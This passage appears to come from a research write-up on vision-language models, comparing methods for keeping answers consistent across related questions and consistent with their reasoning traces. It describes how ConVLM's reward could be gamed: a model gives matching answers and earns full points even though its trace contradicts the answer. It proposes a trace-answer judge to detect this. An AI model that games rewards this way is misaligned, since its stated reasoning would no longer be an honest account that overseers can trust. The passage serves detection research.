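
The ACRE study comes closest, since on MMVU the method greatly raised consistency when the answer options were shuffled but barely changed ordinary consistency between the reasoning trace and the answer. However, the shuffled question reuses the original trace, so the test doesn't compare two separately reasoned answers.

Zhao and colleagues' training with captions made answers more robust but didn't stop reasoning traces from diverging from those answers. This also suggests that the two problems, fragile answers and traces that don't match them, can change independently.

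ConVLM's reward could reduce inconsistency between answers to related questions by increasing inconsistency between traces and answers. Suppose the model correctly answers that the batter has hit the ball, then writes in its second trace that the ball is flying towards him. If it still submits "away", both answers are correct and the second response earns the full 1.5 points, even though its trace contradicts its answer. A reward for following the trace would instead favour "towards", which matches the trace but is inconsistent with the answer about the batter.

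Researchers could run a trace-answer judge on both responses in every ConVBench pair, before and after training. Comparing the results would show whether the answers came to agree because the traces did, or because the model learned to give matching answers despite conflicting traces.
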